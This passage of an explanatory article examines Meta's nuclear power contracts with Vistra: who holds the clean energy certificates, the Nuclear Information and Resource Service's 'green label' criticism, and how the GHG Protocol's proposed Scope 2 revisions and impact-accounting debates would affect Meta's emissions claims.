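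### Who holds the certificates from these plants

All this assumes that Meta gets the certificates, which neither the announcement nor the January 8-K confirms. Meta probably does get them. Vistra's press release described the product as "zero-carbon energy," and Jim Burke said the contracts would support Meta's "sustainable operations." A buyer paying well above the market price would also normally insist on the certificates. If Vistra has kept them, it could sell them to someone else, and Meta would have no market-based claim to the reactors' output.

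It is unclear whether other customers bought these plants' certificates before Meta did. If a city or a retail electricity plan, for example, had been buying them, it would have to find certificates elsewhere or report higher emissions. If nobody had, the output was part of the residual mix, and everyone who uses that mix would report slightly higher emissions.

### The charge that Meta is paying for a green label

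The Nuclear Information and Resource Service, a group that opposes nuclear power, criticized the contracts about a week after the companies announced them. It argued that Meta will keep buying ordinary grid power and is paying Vistra separately for permission to call that power clean. The group said this lets Meta "put a green label on their data centers."

NIRS had not seen the contracts. It inferred their nature from Vistra's statement that the electricity would continue to go to the grid, and from Meta's earlier contract for the Clinton plant in Illinois.

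It is largely right about Clinton. Meta is buying the plant's clean energy attributes, which Foley & Lardner contrasts with buying energy to power data centers. Constellation told Utility Dive that the contract would support Meta's clean energy goals and its operations in the region rather than power data centers directly. The timing also fits, since Meta's purchases begin when the state program that pays for Clinton's certificates ends. NIRS puts the state payments at more than $90 million a year, or roughly $10 per MWh. But Meta's contract is virtual, and such contracts often guarantee the owner a price, so it may help Constellation more than selling only the certificates would.

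The Vistra contracts look different in the company's 8-K, which lists "energy and capacity" separately for each plant and doesn't mention certificates. Companies choose their words carefully in securities filings because investors can sue over misleading statements. World Nuclear News reported that the deal covers "energy, capacity, and uprates." Vistra also reports fixed capacity revenue for years beyond PJM's auctions, which suggests that the contracts include capacity.

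The phrase about the grid is weak evidence for NIRS's reading, because the electricity from any front-of-the-meter plant goes to the grid, whether the buyer has paid for energy, certificates or both. NIRS also found it odd that Meta could buy capacity that Vistra sells in PJM's auctions, but Vistra could credit Meta with the auction payments.

Vistra's cash-flow forecast doesn't show who may call the power carbon-free, because selling energy and capacity at $25 to $31 per MWh above the market price would bring in the same extra money as selling certificates alone for $25 to $31 per MWh.

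So NIRS is probably wrong about what Meta is buying. But its underlying complaint is that Meta's electricity will be no greener than anyone else's and that fossil-fueled plants will meet much of the new demand from data centers. Both points hold for the nuclear plants' existing output even if Meta is buying every MWh.

The charge that Meta is paying only for a label fails for the uprates, which would increase the reactors' output. NIRS mentions the planned 433 MW but leaves it out of its conclusion. If Vistra wouldn't have built the uprates without Meta, the payment adds to the electricity supply.

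### The revision of the Protocol

The rules that would let Meta report zero emissions for this power are being revised. A draft went out for comment in October 2025, and GHG Protocol's *Public Consultation Scope 2* (2025) sets out the proposed changes to the market-based method. The Vistra contracts would fit the proposed rules fairly well.

#### Matching by the hour

Companies can now match a year's certificates against a year's consumption, so certificates from a solar farm's summer output can count toward a data center's use on a winter night. Under the draft, large users would have to match each certificate to electricity they used in the same hour. The exemption thresholds in the consultation were 5, 10 or 50 gigawatt-hours a year in each grid region. The data center in the example uses 1,000 gigawatt-hours a year, so it would have to comply under any of them.

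Reactors suit this rule because they run day and night, as data centers do. The gaps would come when reactors shut down to refuel. If the data center relied on Perry alone and Perry stopped for 30 days, about 82,000 MWh would go unmatched, adding at least 30,000 tons to the market-based figure for that year. With both Ohio plants under contract, Davis-Besse could fill the gap for data centers using up to 908 MW, as long as the two plants didn't refuel at the same time.

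#### Matching by place

The draft would also require deliverability, meaning that the plant could plausibly supply power where the company uses it. The Protocol hasn't yet chosen the American regions for judging this. The options are regions drawn by the Environmental Protection Agency, regions from an Energy Department study, or the wholesale markets. Meta's site in New Albany should share a region with Perry and Davis-Besse under any of the three.

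A Meta data center in Texas could no longer use the plants' certificates because it is outside their market, PJM. A data center in a neighboring market could use them only in hours when its local power price is less than 1.05 times the price at the plant, which indicates that the lines between the markets have room. If power cost $40 per MWh at Perry, a data center just outside PJM could use Perry's certificates for that hour only if its local price was below $42.

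#### Plants that customers already support

Under the draft, no company could claim more than its share of the output of a plant that electricity customers are required to pay for, including through state policies that support nuclear plants. If Ohio's HB 6 subsidy had survived and Meta used 1 percent of the electricity subject to the customer charge that funded it, Meta could claim only 1 percent of the reactors' output, even if it had bought all of that output from Vistra.

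Ohio customers never paid that subsidy, so this rule shouldn't restrict Meta's claim. The federal tax credit for reactors probably doesn't trigger the rule either, because taxpayers in general fund it, rather than the plants' electricity customers. A new state subsidy in Ohio could make the rule apply.

#### Old plants and new ones

The draft does not require the power to come from a new plant, so a reactor from the 1970s would count as fully as one that opened last year.

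The consultation closed in January 2026 with nearly 1,100 responses from 56 countries. GHG Protocol reports that some respondents called an "incrementality" requirement crucial. This would allow companies to make a clean-power claim only if they could link it to a newer project. Others wanted looser rules, arguing that strict ones would discourage companies from buying clean power at all.

Support for hourly matching was low, especially among companies and industry groups. Yet the Protocol's chief executive, Tim Mohin, said that "the plurality of the respondents want a more rigorous standard," according to Trellis' *GHG Protocol adjusts standards update timelines*. Respondents can want stricter rules and still dislike these. Companies, industry groups and consultants also sent 62 percent of the responses, and many would have to do the extra work. The Protocol doesn't treat the consultation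 as a vote.

In July 2026 the Protocol's standards board looked for a way to satisfy both camps. In an informal poll, a supermajority supported developing two market-based measures, each allowing different claims (minutes, GHG Protocol, *Independent Standard Board*, 2026). One would follow the "three pillars" view, which requires clean power to be incremental and to match a company's use in time and place. The other would follow the "market expansion" view, with annual matching and wide or no geographic limits. The board hasn't decided whether companies would have to report both.

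The table shows how Meta's purchase would fare, assuming it holds the certificates.

| Rules | Existing output (2,176 MW) | Uprates (433 MW) |
|---|---|---|
| Present rules | Counts | Count |
| October 2025 draft | Counts for data centers in the same region, in hours when the plants run | Count on the same terms |
| "Three pillars" measure | Probably doesn't count | Could count, depending on how the Protocol defines incremental |
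| "Market expansion" measure | Counts | Count |

Reporting two measures would show the difference between old and new output. Under a strict version of the first measure, only a sixth of Meta's purchase would qualify, and none would qualify until the first uprate is running, which Vistra expects in 2031.

#### Contracts signed under the old rules

Meta may be able to avoid the stricter rules for a long time. The Protocol is considering a legacy clause, broadly supported in the consultation, that would exempt existing long-term contracts from hourly matching and deliverability. The cutoff could be the date the new standard is published or the date it takes effect, and Meta and Vistra signed before either. But the Protocol could limit how long the exemption lasts, or reject it and apply the new rules to all contracts from a single date. The clause predates the idea of a separate incremental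 measure, so it is unclear whether an old contract could count toward that measure.

Trellis reports that a draft of the Protocol's unified corporate standard is due in the second quarter of 2027 and that the standard should take effect in 2028. Business Renewables Centre-Canada expects the next public consultation in the same quarter as the draft. In October, *Carbon Accounting May Be the Most Important Climate Fight* (Worland, 2026) still described the question of who is responsible for each ton as one for "the coming months and years." Meta will therefore almost certainly report its first purchases from Perry under the current rules.

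The Science Based Targets initiative, which sets standards for companies' climate targets, has made hourly matching optional for now, according to Trellis. However, Wright (2026) reports in *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate '100% renewable' tariffs* that major users will have to disclose how closely their consumption matches renewable generation hour by hour.

### What Meta wants to measure

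Meta already reports almost no market-based emissions from electricity. WattTime (2025), a nonprofit that works on emissions data, says in a case study that the company has matched all its electricity use since 2020, with more than 15 gigawatts of long-term clean energy commitments. The Vistra certificates therefore can't lower Meta's market-based figure much, but they can keep it near zero as its data centers use more power.

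Meta has nevertheless argued for a different kind of accounting. In a statement on its sustainability site, Meta said it was ready to move beyond matching megawatt-hours and focus on "emissions impact." It joined Amazon, General Motors, Intel, Salesforce and others in the Emissions First partnership, which wants the Protocol to measure how much carbon a purchase keeps out of the air. The statement predates the 2025 draft, so it doesn't address the draft's specific proposals. WattTime's *Experts warn GHG Protocol's Scope 2 accounting proposal focuses on accuracy* criticizes the draft for neglecting impact. Meta was one of several supporters of the research behind it, but the foundation Climate Breakthrough provided most of the money, and WattTime says the views aren't necessarily those of its sponsors.

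The case for measuring impact is that a MWh of clean power avoids more carbon on some grids than on others. A new solar farm can avoid far more in a region that burns a lot of coal than in one that already has plenty of solar power at noon. Under hourly and local matching, a company with a data center in the solar-rich region gets no credit for choosing a solar farm in the coal-burning one.

Critics suspect that the change would make the rules easier on big buyers. NewClimate Institute (2024) called the partnership's proposals a loosening of the current rules and preferred hourly, local matching, which Google supports. Estimates of avoided emissions depend on assumptions about what would have happened without the purchase, and generous assumptions make any purchase look good.

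That choice makes a large difference for the Vistra contracts. Suppose each extra MWh of demand in PJM causes 0.5 tons of emissions and each extra MWh of clean power avoids the same amount. The hydrogen studies cited earlier imply 0.36 to 0.73 tons. At 0.5 tons, the data center adds 500,000 tons a year before its owner buys anything.

| What the data center's owner buys | Location-based | Market-based | Actual change in emissions |
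|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary grid power | 369,000 tons | 369,000 tons | +500,000 tons |
| 1 TWh from a reactor that would have run anyway | 369,000 tons | 0 | +500,000 tons |
| 1 TWh from an uprate that needed the contract | 369,000 tons | 0 | 0 |

Under the market-based method, the second and third purchases both count as zero emissions, although only the third avoids any carbon. Meta is right to criticize the present system for this. But under a strict measure of impact, Meta would also get no credit for most of the power it is buying from Vistra, unless Perry or Davis-Besse would otherwise have closed. Under a looser measure, Meta might get credit for 0.5 tons for every MWh under contract, including those the reactors were already producing. For the two plants' existing output, that would come to almost 8.8 million tons a year.

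The GHG Protocol is working on a separate impact statement that companies would publish alongside their ordinary emissions figures. The idea had broad support in an earlier round of comments, according to the organization's minutes. In its 2025 consultation, the GHG Protocol said that impact estimates, such as avoided emissions, are measured against what would have happened otherwise and should stay separate from a company's inventory. If that rule is kept, Meta couldn't use avoided emissions in one place to cancel the location-based emissions of a data center in another.
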